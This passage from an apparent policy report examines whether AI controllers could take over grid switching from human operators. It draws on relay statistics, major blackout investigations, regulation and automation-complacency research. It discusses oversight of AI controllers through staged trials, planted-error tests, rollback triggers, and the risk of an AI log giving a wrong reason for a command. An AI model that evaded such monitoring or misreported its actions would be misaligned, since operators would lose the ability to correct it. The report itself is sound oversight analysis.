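The relay industry's reporting process could work for AI controllers almost unchanged. According to Sticht, American owners generally have 120 days to find out whether their protection misoperated. They must then correct the cause and consider whether the same flaw exists at other sites, or explain why no correction is possible. Engineers from other companies review the reports. However, ReliabilityFirst finds that owners often choose not to correct a report after a reviewer's comments, or forget to update it once they have found the cause. Individual reports are also confidential, so outsiders see only totals. Regulators could fix this for AI controllers by making the individual reports available to whoever reviews the safety case.

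Independent checking also carries over to AI controllers. WECC recommends that someone other than the person who did the wiring check it, and that critical lines have hardware-in-the-loop tests. The tap changer engineers played the recording of the real fault into a relay with a more sensitive element and found that this element would have picked up the fault four cycles, or about 67 milliseconds, before the ordinary one. This kind of test would suit an AI controller particularly well. Utilities that replay recorded jobs through each new version of a controller could add recorded faults, repeating each case many times if the model's answers vary.

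Much of the confidence in relays comes from being able to explain an error afterwards. When engineers find a wrong setting, they can correct it and search the files for other relays with the same setting. Only 6% of western misoperations in 2024 had an unknown cause, against 17% in Texas in 2025. ReliabilityFirst considers misoperations with unknown causes to be at high risk of recurring, since nobody has fixed the underlying problem. Most errors by a neural network would belong in that category, and retraining the network on the failed case is closer to replacing a relay without finding out why it failed than to correcting a wrong setting.

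During Brazil's blackout of August 2023, power swung faster than the designers of several automatic schemes had assumed. Engineers could still compare the speed of the swing with the schemes' settings afterwards and design replacements.

Relays and planned switching also differ in which kind of error is more dangerous. Utilities tolerate a 5% misoperation rate in relays because the great majority of errors are needless trips, which the grid can usually absorb. In planned switching, the fatal error is often a needless action, so an AI controller for planned work should usually lean towards doing nothing, whereas a relay leans towards tripping. If 5% of the AI controller's 50,000 jobs a year contained a wrong action, that would be 2,500 jobs.

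Relay errors are also mostly local. The 1,085 misoperations of 2024 occurred among thousands of separately configured devices owned by many companies, and a bad setting in Ohio has no effect on a line in Oregon. Averages across these devices are fairly stable from year to year, so a regulator can interpret a change from 6.3% to 5.6%. A steady average would be much weaker evidence for a fleet running one model, because all the copies can fail together.

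## What grid accidents and attacks show

Misoperation rates measure errors in individual devices, but the worst grid failures came from several errors together. Official investigators reconstruct such failures, sometimes to the second, and their reports can be used to test particular claims in a safety case. No AI system chose the switching in the cases below, but they are evidence about what an AI controller would depend on: its data, the protection beneath it, and the people who would have to fix what went wrong.

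### Ohio, 2003: alarms that stopped without anyone noticing

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected an area with about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), it cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, and some places had no power for four days.

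The trouble began at about 14:14 in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, when the program that raised alarms for the operators stalled while processing one of them. New data piled up behind it, and at 14:41 the server running the program failed. The system moved everything to a backup server as designed, including the stalled alarm program, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Both failures automatically paged the IT staff, who by 15:08 had restarted the first server and confirmed that every expected process was running. These included the alarm program, which was still frozen. The IT staff did not check with the operators, who first mentioned the missing alarms at 15:42, almost an hour and a half after the alarms stopped.

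The operators had no reason to think a quiet screen was wrong. Some displays that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. The pens on the paper charts kept drawing, but in straight lines because they were repeating the last valid measurement, and there is no sign that anybody noticed.

Between 15:05 and 15:41, three 345 kV lines tripped after touching trees that had grown too tall beneath them. None was overloaded; they were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings. Protection acted correctly each time, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. People outside FirstEnergy could see parts of the problem. A neighbouring utility told FirstEnergy that a line had tripped and reclosed at 14:27, but the operator dismissed the information as inaccurate or irrelevant. Staff at a nuclear plant and two regional coordinators also telephoned. One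 of those coordinators had received alarms, but its staff, who had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, missed them.

At 16:05:57 a relay tripped the line between the Sammis and Star substations, although the line had no fault, and this set off the cascade. Relays of this type estimate the distance to a short circuit by dividing the voltage by the current. A badly overloaded line at low voltage gives the same small result as a distant fault, so the relay opened the breaker as its settings required.

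NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to what people and organisations did or failed to do, rather than to "the alarm processor failed" or "a tree contacted a power line". That is fair, but the alarm failure still matters for an AI controller, which would have received the same frozen numbers from the same servers. Simple checks for stale data would probably catch those today. Getting a controller to act on a telephone call that contradicts its own measurements is harder, and a safety case would need to include trials of this. It should also require a better test after a restart than checking that processes are running. If the IT staff had sent one test alarm at 15:08, they would have found the fault an hour before the cascade.

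### Florida, 2008: protection disabled by hand

On 26 February 2008, a fault at a single Miami substation cut off power to about 950,000 customers. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2009), a settlement between the US energy regulator and Florida Power and Light, sets out the agreed facts.

The Flagami substation had two shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage when connected. The switch for one of them had malfunctioned twice in the previous three days, so the company sent an engineer to test it. He disabled both the reactor's main protection and the backup that acts if a breaker sticks, and the reactor stayed live without either for about 37 minutes. He told the dispatcher in the control centre about disabling the main protection but not the backup. The dispatcher later told investigators that he had not understood that any protection was off. Nobody told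 the system operator, who supervised the dispatchers, that protection was off, and the system operator's screens did not show it.

Company policy required the engineer to check that the switch contained its insulating gas. The indicator showed gas, but it had failed, and the switch's contacts had fused together. The dispatcher opened the switch at his request. An arc burned for 17 to 19 seconds and spread to the neighbouring switch, where it became a short circuit on all three phases. With the local protection off, relays elsewhere took about 1.7 seconds to clear it, roughly 14 times the British limit at a similar voltage. The disturbance tripped 22 lines and 4,300 MW of generation. Florida's reliability council (FRCC, 2008) describes the result as an underfrequency load-shedding event, meaning that automatic equipment disconnected customers because the lost generation had lowered the grid's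 frequency. Staff restored 56% of the company's affected customers within an hour and all of those with firm supply contracts within three.

T&D World's *Florida Outage* (2008) reported the company's preliminary finding that its procedures already prohibited removing both levels of protection at once. NERC (2008) named the decision to disable the relays as the root cause. The engineer was highly trained, but nothing physically prevented the relays from being disabled.

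An AI controller in the dispatcher's place would have received a reasonable request from a qualified person who had just inspected the equipment. To refuse it, the controller would have needed to know that both levels of protection were off, which no screen showed. The safety case would therefore have to show that the controller learns the state of the protection from the relays themselves, and that a separate interlock blocks switching when both levels are off. Florida Power and Light later took a step in that direction when it began installing automatic remote monitoring of the fuses in its protection circuits.

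The settlement also records that NERC and the Florida council reviewed the company's control centre in April 2007, ten months before the outage. They concluded that the company had resolved every recommendation from an earlier review, including one about the supervision of dispatchers. Regulators should remember this when a supplier offers a satisfactory audit as evidence.

### Arizona and Southern California, 2011: a skipped step and eleven minutes

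The 2011 outage started with the kind of job an AI controller would plan. A technician was isolating a bank of capacitors on a 500 kV line at the North Gila substation in Arizona. The operator read out the steps by telephone and the technician repeated them. While arranging help for a later step, the technician wrote the completion time of one step on the wrong line of his list of steps. When he looked back at it, he skipped two steps, one of which would have given the line's current another path. He then opened a disconnector that was carrying load, which drew an arc, and protection tripped the line.

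The grid should have survived the loss of one line, and this one had tripped on 7 July without causing wider problems. But 8 September was hot, demand was near its peak, and power stations in San Diego and northern Mexico were running well below their summer maximum. According to FERC and NERC (2012), the power the line had carried shifted immediately to lower-voltage routes further north and overloaded three transformers there.

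Engineers had set the relays on two of those transformers to trip at 127% of normal rating. The emergency rating, which operators may use for a limited time, was 110%. Operators could therefore respond to an overload between 110% and 127%, but above that the relays disconnected the transformer before anyone could act. More transformers, lines and generators tripped, until a single corridor carried all the power flowing into San Diego. That overloaded the corridor and triggered an automatic scheme at the San Onofre nuclear station, which separated the San Diego area from the grid to its north. The two reactors at San Onofre shut down, and San Diego and part of northern Mexico went dark. About 2.7 million customers lost power in 11 minutes. In that time the regional reliability coordinator issued no instructions, and the utilities' operators did little.

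The fault lay in the studies behind the settings, and the San Diego blackout did not require any relay in this chain to malfunction. Nobody had worked out how the protection and the separation scheme would interact, and the utilities had left the overloaded transformers out of their studies because most of the network beneath them ran at only 92 kV. As a result, the official limits on two major routes were invalid that day.

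An AI controller that stayed within every approved limit of its operating envelope would have been running an insecure grid without detecting the problem. It would also have needed accurate models of neighbouring networks, which the inquiry found several companies lacked. With a correct model of the whole region, however, a controller would have had enough time in those 11 minutes to increase generation near San Diego or disconnect a small part of the load. FERC and NERC thought that better forecasts of the effects of losing the line might have prevented the cascade without the need for a fast response.

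### Ukraine, 2015, and later attacks on control equipment

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened breakers at dozens of Ukrainian substations and cut off about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies. According to an American government team that later interviewed the companies' staff, the intruders had obtained genuine passwords beforehand, came in through the companies' own remote-access connections, and used the operators' own control programs. Staff at one company watched the cursor move across a screen and open breakers one by one, and no relay blocked the commands because they were valid.

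The intruders also tried to hinder recovery. They corrupted devices that linked the substations to the control centres, so operators could not close the breakers remotely. They wiped computers and flooded one company's call centre with calls. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring supply within hours, but two months later the companies were still not operating normally.

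A year later, attackers used a program that automatically sent commands to open breakers at one transmission substation near Kyiv. Engineers restored supply in a little over an hour, again by hand. The security company Dragos later concluded that another part of the program was meant to disable protective relays, so that crews would re-energise the substation without protection and damage the equipment. That part seems to have failed, but it was an attempt to cause deliberately what had happened by accident in Florida, so a recovery crew should check the relays before closing any breakers.

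In December 2025, attackers broke into control equipment at the grid connection points of more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. According to CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, the distribution companies lost communication with the farms, but the farms kept generating. The equipment could keep running without instructions, so nobody lost supply. A substation without operators would also have to keep running without instructions, possibly for days, until somebody replaced the damaged device.

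An AI controller would hold the same kind of access that the intruders stole in Ukraine. Attackers who captured it would control every site it served, which is another reason to keep the limits on its authority where it cannot change them. The case also shows the value of a control inside the substation that still works when the network is compromised.

### North Hyde, 2025: a warning from 2018

The North Hyde substation in west London had three large transformers linking the 275 kV grid to the local network, two in service and one energised on standby. At 23:21 on 20 March 2025, one of the transformers in service, SGT3, caught fire after a short circuit in a bushing, the insulated fitting through which a conductor enters the tank. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) by NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found that protection disconnected SGT3 in about 110 milliseconds and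 that an automatic scheme immediately connected the standby transformer, without any customer losing supply.

The scheme connected the standby transformer to the same high-voltage circuit as SGT1, the remaining transformer, which stood next to the fire. After 28 minutes, heat, smoke or flying debris caused SGT1's protection to trip that circuit, disconnecting both transformers. This cut power to 71,655 customers and part of Heathrow Airport, and the airport closed. Cedrec's *Heathrow substation fire blamed on preventable safety failures* (2025) reports more than 1,300 cancelled flights.

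Every automatic step worked as its designers intended, but none took account of the fire. A controller that did, or a person watching a camera, could have started moving customers to other substations as soon as the alarm came in. After the supply failed, the local network company moved about 42,000 customers in 41 minutes. Some of them might have kept their power if the transfers had begun at 23:21. This is a reasonable argument for a more capable controller, though it benefits from hindsight.

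The main errors were years old. In July 2018, an oil sample from the bushing had shown moisture at a level that National Grid's guidance described as "an imminent fault". The reading was entered in the company's online records, but nobody acted on it. Planned maintenance was postponed several times. SGT3 scored 12.7 on the company's scale from 0 (new) to 100 (end of life), because the score left out bushings. The fire suppression system had not worked since at least 2022, and nobody had a process for assessing the combined risk to the site.

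An AI controller could have read the 2018 record, but if it had relied on the health score, it would have treated SGT3 as nearly new. A safety case for removing operators would normally assume that equipment is in reasonable condition, so it needs evidence about maintenance records as well as the controller, including a search for warnings that never led to any work.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025: faster than people could switch

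On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply in about 90 seconds. On its page *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first of its kind. A panel of 49 experts found many interacting causes, most of them related to voltage.

Some of the power in an alternating-current grid, called reactive power, flows back and forth without doing any work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby, and lightly loaded lines produce it, which raises the voltage.

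Half an hour before the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, power began to swing back and forth across the grid, first mainly within the peninsula and then between large parts of Europe. The voltage was at times low during the swings, so operators disconnected some shunt reactors to raise it. Operators in Spain and France also cut exports and reconnected lines under an agreed protocol, and the swings died down. These measures raised the voltage too, because they left lines more lightly loaded. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the findings, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to connect the rest by hand and did not have time.

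Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence that followed. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped on high voltage, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later, 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and within two more seconds another 928 MW disconnected in several provinces. Each loss removed plants that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again and more plants tripped. By 12:33:24 the last link to France had disconnected.

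Automatic load shedding operated as designed but could not stop the collapse. It responds to low frequency, whereas this emergency came from high voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to reduce the load on the lines and raise the voltage further. Other relays cut the links to France once Spain and Portugal had fallen out of step with the rest of Europe, which had no significant disturbance. Within half a minute, automatic equipment had spread the failure in Spain and contained it at the border.

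Some of the generators' relays had wrong settings and tripped too early, but even correct settings left little margin. Spanish rules allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times and required power stations to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The margin was 5 kV at most, and some plants had none.

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argued in June that its reactors and capacitors operated correctly and that the generators had failed to absorb reactive power as the rules required. The expert panel agreed that some generators had underperformed, but also faulted the manually operated reactors and the regulations. pv magazine reports another finding, that operators could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying. An AI controller with the same data could not have detected this gap either.

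The panel recommended automatic control of the reactors. Of the cases here, this is the clearest argument for taking a decision away from people, but it supports using a fixed rule. A device that connects a reactor when the voltage has stayed above a set level for a few seconds does not need machine learning, and engineers can test it completely.

This type of failure may not be isolated. ENTSO-E's final report on a blackout in North Macedonia, published in April 2026, also attributed the outage to high voltage, according to Balkan Green Energy News.

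### Comparing the cases

The six main cases differ greatly in how much time anyone had to intervene.

| Case | Time between first warning and loss of supply | Longest wait for restoration | Claim of a safety case that it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2003 | Nearly two hours after the alarms stopped | Four days | The controller detects that its own information has failed |
| Florida, 2008 | 37 minutes with protection disabled | About three hours | Nobody can switch equipment that has no protection |
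| Arizona and California, 2011 | Up to 11 minutes after the line tripped | 12 hours | The approved limits are correct for that day's grid |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Months after the first intrusion | Several hours | An intruder with valid access can do only limited harm |
| North Hyde, 2025 | 28 minutes after the fire began, and over six years after the moisture reading | About 12 and a half hours for households | The equipment is in the condition the records suggest |
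| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | About 90 seconds after the voltage began to rise | 16 hours | The automatic defences cover the hazards that occur |

Faster decisions would have helped most in Spain, and perhaps in California. In Ohio and Florida, the control room staff had plenty of time but lacked a fact that somebody else had, so a faster decision-maker with the same information would have made the same mistake sooner.

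People started most of these failures, but few of those people were control-room operators. The others were managers who let the trees grow, an engineer and a technician on site, maintenance planners, and whoever chose the relay settings. An AI controller that replaced the operators would still have to deal with these people's errors. The Florida dispatcher comes closest to being an exception, but he carried out the command that set off the failure at the engineer's request. In Spain, operators' responses to the swings helped raise the voltage, but they were following the agreed protocol, and a controller trained on it would probably have done the same.

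In Ohio, California and Spain, automatic equipment followed its rules correctly and made things worse. In each place, a relay protected one piece of equipment or one region by shifting the problem to the next. A local rule cannot account for this effect unless someone has studied the whole grid. These events are the best argument for a controller with a wider view, but they also show the risk of having 500 controllers that each protect their own substation.

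### Switching by hand as recovery

In all six cases, people restored the supply. Ukraine is the best example because crews could still restore it after remote control was lost. They needed breakers with local controls, enough staff within driving distance, and someone who knew the correct switching order.

Manual switching is slow when the site is dangerous. The first fire engine reached North Hyde at 23:28, but firefighters could not start work on the fire until 05:36 the next morning, because engineers first had to isolate the equipment, fit portable earths at several places and write a permit covering three locations. The review found this time reasonable. Heathrow had two other supply points, but its engineers had to reconfigure the airport's network by hand. Its plan allowed 10 to 12 hours for this, and power reached all the terminals by 10:56 that morning.

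Recovery also depends on systems that can fail in the same accident. In Spain, several attempts to restart the grid from local power stations failed, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Telephones stopped working at some distribution companies and generators. Heise's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reports at least seven indirect deaths, three of them from carbon monoxide produced by emergency generators. A safety case that counted only electrocutions would miss these deaths, which were not caused by a bad switching command.

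Ukraine's companies had to send crews to dozens of sites, but a failure in a fleet of AI controllers could affect hundreds. If a bad update forced a utility to run 500 substations by hand, and each of its 50 crews needed an hour to drive to each site and half an hour to do the switching, the last substation would wait 15 hours. By then its batteries might have run down. A utility that had closed its control room would also have to find 50 crews who still knew how to do the work.

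### What accident reports leave out

Six cases in 22 years are too few to estimate any rate, and investigators chose them because they were disasters. Suppose that 1,000 times a year something goes wrong that would cause a blackout if nobody intervened, and that operators prevent the blackout in 995 of these cases. Investigators would then write five reports, all about operators who failed. A utility that read them might replace the operators with a controller. Blackouts would double to ten if the controller handled 990 cases correctly, and fall to one if it handled 999. The utility could not predict the result from the five reports, because nobody writes reports on the 995 cases that operators handled.

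Accidents can also leave investigators without the evidence they need. The fire at North Hyde overwrote SGT1's protection records, so NESO could not determine which protection had tripped the transformer. In Spain, about 208 MW of small wind and solar plant reduced output or disconnected for unknown reasons. The expert panel wanted a permanent data-sharing agreement so that legal negotiations would not delay the next inquiry. A language-model agent would add another problem, because its log might explain a command fluently but give the wrong reason for it.

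The reports are not all neutral, either. The Florida facts come from a settlement in which the company paid $25 million without admitting a violation, and Red Eléctrica published its account while others were still investigating its conduct. Each inquiry also leads to changes, such as the mandatory reliability rules that the US and Canadian governments sought after 2003, so the next accident happens on a somewhat different grid.

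Utilities could fill the largest gap themselves. Bonneville requires switching to stop when anyone has reason to believe a step is improper, and each stop already leads to a telephone call to the dispatcher. If dispatchers recorded the reason for every call and what the crew found, a few years of records would show how often human judgement prevents an accident and what prompts people to intervene. Developers could then test an AI controller on the same situations and count how often it stopped the switching.

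## Official advice, staged trials and people as the fallback

None of the main bodies that advise utilities on AI recommends removing people from switching decisions. But most of the advice is voluntary, and utilities still have to decide on what basis to give a controller more autonomy and who would step in if it failed.

### Voluntary guidance

In December 2025 CISA and its partner agencies advised owners of industrial plant to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety and the delays that AI can introduce. They warned that when AI acts directly on equipment, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plant. Issuing a work permit is a safety decision, so a utility following this advice would not let a language-model agent issue permits on its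 own authority.

CISA's guidance uses the word "limit" rather than "prohibit", which leaves room for AI control with safeguards. It advises owners to set thresholds at which a plant reverts to non-AI systems, but suggests no figures. It also recommends first asking whether an established technology would do the job, as it would have for Spain's reactors. The guidance covers all critical infrastructure, so it has no specific advice on earths, permits or busbars.

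Stewart and colleagues address substation work more directly in a September 2025 white paper for the US Department of Energy. They rated uses of AI by the harm that an attack or failure could cause, and gave autonomous grid control the highest of their four ratings. In their view, AI that controls a transmission breaker should work under human supervision, while AI that writes outage messages to customers can run by itself.

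They also rated the consequences of not using AI. For autonomous control the rating was only "moderate", because people may struggle with real-time trade-offs as grids become more complex. For fault detection it was "high", because outages could last longer and crews could learn of fallen lines later. On these ratings, utilities have more to gain from AI that helps people locate faults than from AI that acts alone. The ratings are the judgement of four researchers, who warn that a use they call moderate could be high at another utility.

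A more detailed method may come from *SAFERai.power*, a programme launched in August 2026 by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. EPRI distinguishes advisory systems, supervised action, guarded autonomy and "exceptional autonomous use", and plans stronger safeguards for systems with more access, more authority to issue commands and wider reach. It plans to publish templates for safety and reliability cases 13 to 18 months into the programme, and the full set of open-source tools in 2028. Suppliers and utilities will provide separate evidence, because a sound product can still be dangerous if a utility gives it the wrong permissions.

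T&D World lists NERC, the grid operators PJM and MISO, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the founding members. NERC's involvement gives the templates a better chance of influencing future rules, but technology companies have an interest in templates that their products can pass. EPRI charges members between $15,000 and $40,000 a year according to size, and says a larger fee does not give a member more influence.

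### Rules with legal force

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* is the binding rule in North America that bears most directly on removing operators. The current version, which FERC approved in November 2018, requires each transmission operator to staff its real-time operating positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. Anyone without a certificate may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at that position, who keeps ultimate responsibility. Every violation is graded "severe". The standard covers the bulk grid, roughly the network at 100 kV and above, so a utility with only lower-voltage substations could close its control room without breaching it.

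The standard does not mention AI. An AI controller could choose every switching step as long as a certified person held the operator position, and the standard sets no limit on how many substations that person may watch. Auditors check lists of positions, certificates and work schedules, none of which shows whether the operator could have noticed and stopped a bad command. A utility could therefore let human oversight lapse and still comply. A utility that openly closed its control room would have to argue that it no longer had any real-time operating positions, which would be hard to reconcile with the standard's purpose.

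The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if they are "intended to be used as safety components" in the supply of electricity. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The Act matches these measures to the risk and the system's degree of autonomy, and it does not require a person to approve each action. A utility could therefore drop individual approvals, but it probably could not remove everyone able to intervene.

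It is less clear whether an AI controller is a safety component. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), not every AI system in critical infrastructure is high-risk. The 2024 Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people, which fits a switching controller well. But the Act's introductory recitals describe infrastructure safety components as parts that protect the infrastructure without being necessary for it to work, and a controller that does all the switching is necessary. A supplier could use that wording to argue that the duties do not apply.

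The duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already in service by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply eventually. A privately owned utility that installed a controller in November 2027 and froze the model might never have to meet the duties. Freezing the model would also protect its statistical record, so the utility would have two reasons to leave known faults uncorrected.

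Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) reports that, as of August, no US state utility commission had specifically addressed AI in utility operations. Only Arizona's had opened a formal inquiry, which covered forecasting, procurement and planning. NERC's cybersecurity standards may have more effect in practice, because utilities would find it hard to meet their change-management rules with a model that the developer updates often.

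### Five stages of a trial

Stewart and colleagues recommend introducing AI in phases. A utility would first run the system alongside its operators for some months, then let it recommend actions for people to approve, and finally automate specific functions. CISA recommends testing before these phases, first on dedicated equipment and then on realistic systems that are not in service, including hardware-in-the-loop rigs. Neither specifies when a controller should return to an earlier stage. The criteria below are one way to adapt the advice to switching.

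| Stage | Evidence it yields | Reason to move on | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice: the controller answers questions and operators plan the switching | Whether it reads alarms, drawings and outage reports correctly | Operators who check its answers against the original records find few errors | It invents a device, a rating or a crew's position |
| Shadow running: it plans every job on live data, but nobody carries out its plans | Where it differs from operators on ordinary jobs | Engineers can explain every difference, and it refuses a large set of staged hazardous jobs | It produces a dangerous plan on a job like those it has already passed |
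| Human approval: it carries out a job once an operator approves the plan | How real switches and crews respond to its decisions, and how many planted errors operators catch | No dangerous plan reaches an operator over an agreed number of jobs | Operators approve planted errors, or approve plans faster than they could read them |
| Supervised action: it acts unless an operator stops it | How often operators step in, and whether they do so in time | Operators rarely step in, and engineers find that few of those interventions were necessary | An operator has to stop a dangerous command, or tries to and is too late |
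| Autonomy for named tasks: it acts with nobody watching | A service record for those tasks only | Each new task starts again at shadow running | A dangerous command, a model update, or conditions outside the operating envelope |

Grid operators already use AI at the advice stage. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes tools that give human operators real-time insights and recommendations, and California's grid operator has tried an AI assistant for outage reports. Wrong advice does little harm if a human operator checks it, but a system that gives good advice may still issue bad commands.

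Shadow running is safe, but it does not show what would happen after the controller made a mistake. Suppose the controller would open transformer T2's breaker and the operator correctly opens T1's. The next measurements show T1 disconnected, so the controller plans its second step from the operator's correct action. To see the consequences of its mistake, engineers would have to continue the controller's version of the job in a simulator. Crews also telephone the operator, not the controller, so it never receives answers to the questions it would have asked. Operators should not see the controller's plans during this stage, because agreement would then partly reflect its influence on them.

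Human approval exposes the controller to the results of its own choices, but little can be learned from the approval rate, since operators may be approving out of habit. A utility can measure how well operators check plans by planting faulty ones among the real ones, with a separate block to stop anyone from carrying them out. If operators approved 60 of 200 planted plans, they would be missing about 30% of such errors. They might miss more of the real errors, because nobody designed those to be found.

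Under supervised action, the operator can intervene only before a command takes effect. The controller could announce each planned command a minute in advance, which would hardly delay a maintenance job. But an operator watching dozens of announcements an hour would have little chance of spotting a dangerous one.

The triggers for going back have to be strict, because a trial produces very few serious errors. Suppose a utility claims that its controller makes a dangerous plan in no more than one job in 10,000, and tests it at ten substations that together carry out 1,000 jobs a year. If the claim is true, the chance of seeing a dangerous plan in a year is at most about 10%. A single one should therefore send the controller back, without debate over whether it was bad luck. A year with no dangerous plans is much weaker evidence for the claim, since a controller ten times worse than claimed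 would have a 37% chance of such a year.

Managers who have announced a project are likely to explain away a bad result, so the utility should write down its decision criteria before the trial. Idaho National Laboratory's *COGNITO*, a self-assessment tool for grid operators, asks users to define measurable criteria for moving from pilot to production and to record how well their current system performs. It leaves the choice of criteria to each utility, but for breaker control the utility should agree them with an outside assessor.

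Stewart and colleagues also suggest that utilities could relax rule-based checks on the AI's recommendations as trust in it grows. This seems a mistake for switching, because the checks take little effort to run and the record that justified the trust would have come from a system that included them.

At every stage except the last, operators are still working and can take back control immediately. If the utility disbands its control room, nobody will be there to take over when a trigger in the last row is met.

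### Why a 99% match is weak evidence

As an example of a success criterion, Stewart and colleagues suggest that the AI's recommendations should be correct 99% of the time in the pilot. The simplest way to measure this would be to count how often the controller and the operator chose the same action. That figure would indicate whether the controller can do routine work, but a controller could score well and still be completely unable to recognise danger.

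Suppose one job in 1,000 contains a hidden hazard, such as a temporary generator missing from the drawings, and the operator notices something odd and stops. A controller that never stops but otherwise copies the operator perfectly would match the operator on 99.9% of jobs, so it would pass the test despite failing on every hazard. A controller that recognised every hazard but chose a different, equally safe order of steps in 2% of jobs would match on 98% and fail the test.

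The pilot's ten substations carry out about 500 jobs in six months. At one hazard per 1,000 jobs, there is a 61% chance that the pilot includes no hazards. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1% of hazards, the controller would have to handle about 300 in a row correctly. Encountering that many would take around 300,000 jobs, or six years of work across all 500 substations.

Staging the hazards is much faster. Engineers could stage 300 of them on a test rig or at a training substation, ideally based on records of why dispatchers and crews stopped real jobs. They would mix in routine jobs so that a controller could not pass by always refusing. The trial would still cover only hazards that somebody has met or imagined.

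The controller and the operators can also agree and both be wrong. Operators leave out a step without anyone noticing in perhaps 300 of the fleet's jobs a year. A controller trained on their records could learn to leave out the same steps, and each shared omission would count as a success. Reviewers therefore have to check a sample of the matches as well as the disagreements.

### Taking over when the controller fails

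Most official advice assumes that people can take over when AI fails. Stewart and colleagues compare this to an autopilot, which hands control back to the pilots in complex or uncertain conditions, so people get the hardest cases at short notice.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, including dealing with the automation's failures. People who rarely do a job by hand lose the physical skill and some of the knowledge they need for diagnosis, because keeping that knowledge depends on using it often. Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had learned to run them manually, and that later operators would not have that experience.

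In a utility's own trial, the operators supervising the AI controller in its first year would have spent years planning switching themselves. If they caught most of its errors, that would be weak evidence that operators hired ten years later, who had only ever watched the controller, could do the same. The utility would therefore have to continue the planted-error tests for as long as it relied on people as a fallback.

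Bainbridge also noted that process plant operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. By that measure, the collapse in Spain and Portugal and the cascade in California would have been over before a newly summoned operator understood the situation. At North Hyde, where supply lasted 28 minutes after the fire began, a well-practised operator might just have had time.

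Driving experiments give shorter times, but for an easier task. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control of an automated car in non-emergency conditions. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were slower and more variable when they had been reading. A driver can see the road by looking up, whereas a control-room operator has to work out the positions of dozens of switches, where the crews are, and which operation the controller was carrying out.

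People also tend to miss the moment when they should step in. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers do several tasks at once while an automatic system monitored gauges for them. The volunteers caught about four-fifths of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but about a third when its reliability was constant. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students flew a simulated aircraft with or without a computer that prompted them about important events. When the computer failed to prompt them, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only their instruments.

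These volunteers were not grid operators, and professionals might do better, but Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed such studies and concluded that experts also become complacent and that practice alone does not overcome it. An AI controller that is right 999 times in 1,000 is the kind of system that people stop checking.

Some skills fade faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising failed instruments. By analogy, an operator who had supervised an AI controller for years would still know how to open a breaker, but might be slow to realise that a position reading was false.

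Regular practice would help. If 100 operators share the fleet's 50,000 jobs a year and do one in ten by hand, each does about 50 a year, or one a week. This would give up a tenth of the labour that automation would otherwise save. Storm restoration is too rare to practise this way, so operators need a simulator for it. In the United States, NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* already requires a systematic training programme for operators, and the version that FERC approved in 2010 included emergency training for all of them. CISA recommends teaching staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or their own senses.

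### Travelling to an unattended site

Some failures need a person at the substation, and it may take an hour or more to get there. Suppose a disconnector on T1 sticks partway at 18:00, leaving T2 to carry the whole load. The load passes T2's limit of 40 MVA at 18:30 and reaches 43 MVA at 19:00. A crew an hour's drive away arrives at 19:00 and needs half an hour to make the switch safe and restore T1. From 18:30 to 19:30, a person or an automated system has to move up to 3 MVA of load elsewhere or disconnect the customers using it.

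If the same thing happens at another substation an hour further on and there is only one crew, that site waits until 21:00. A flood or heavy snow could double these times, and several sites are likely to need help at once during a storm.

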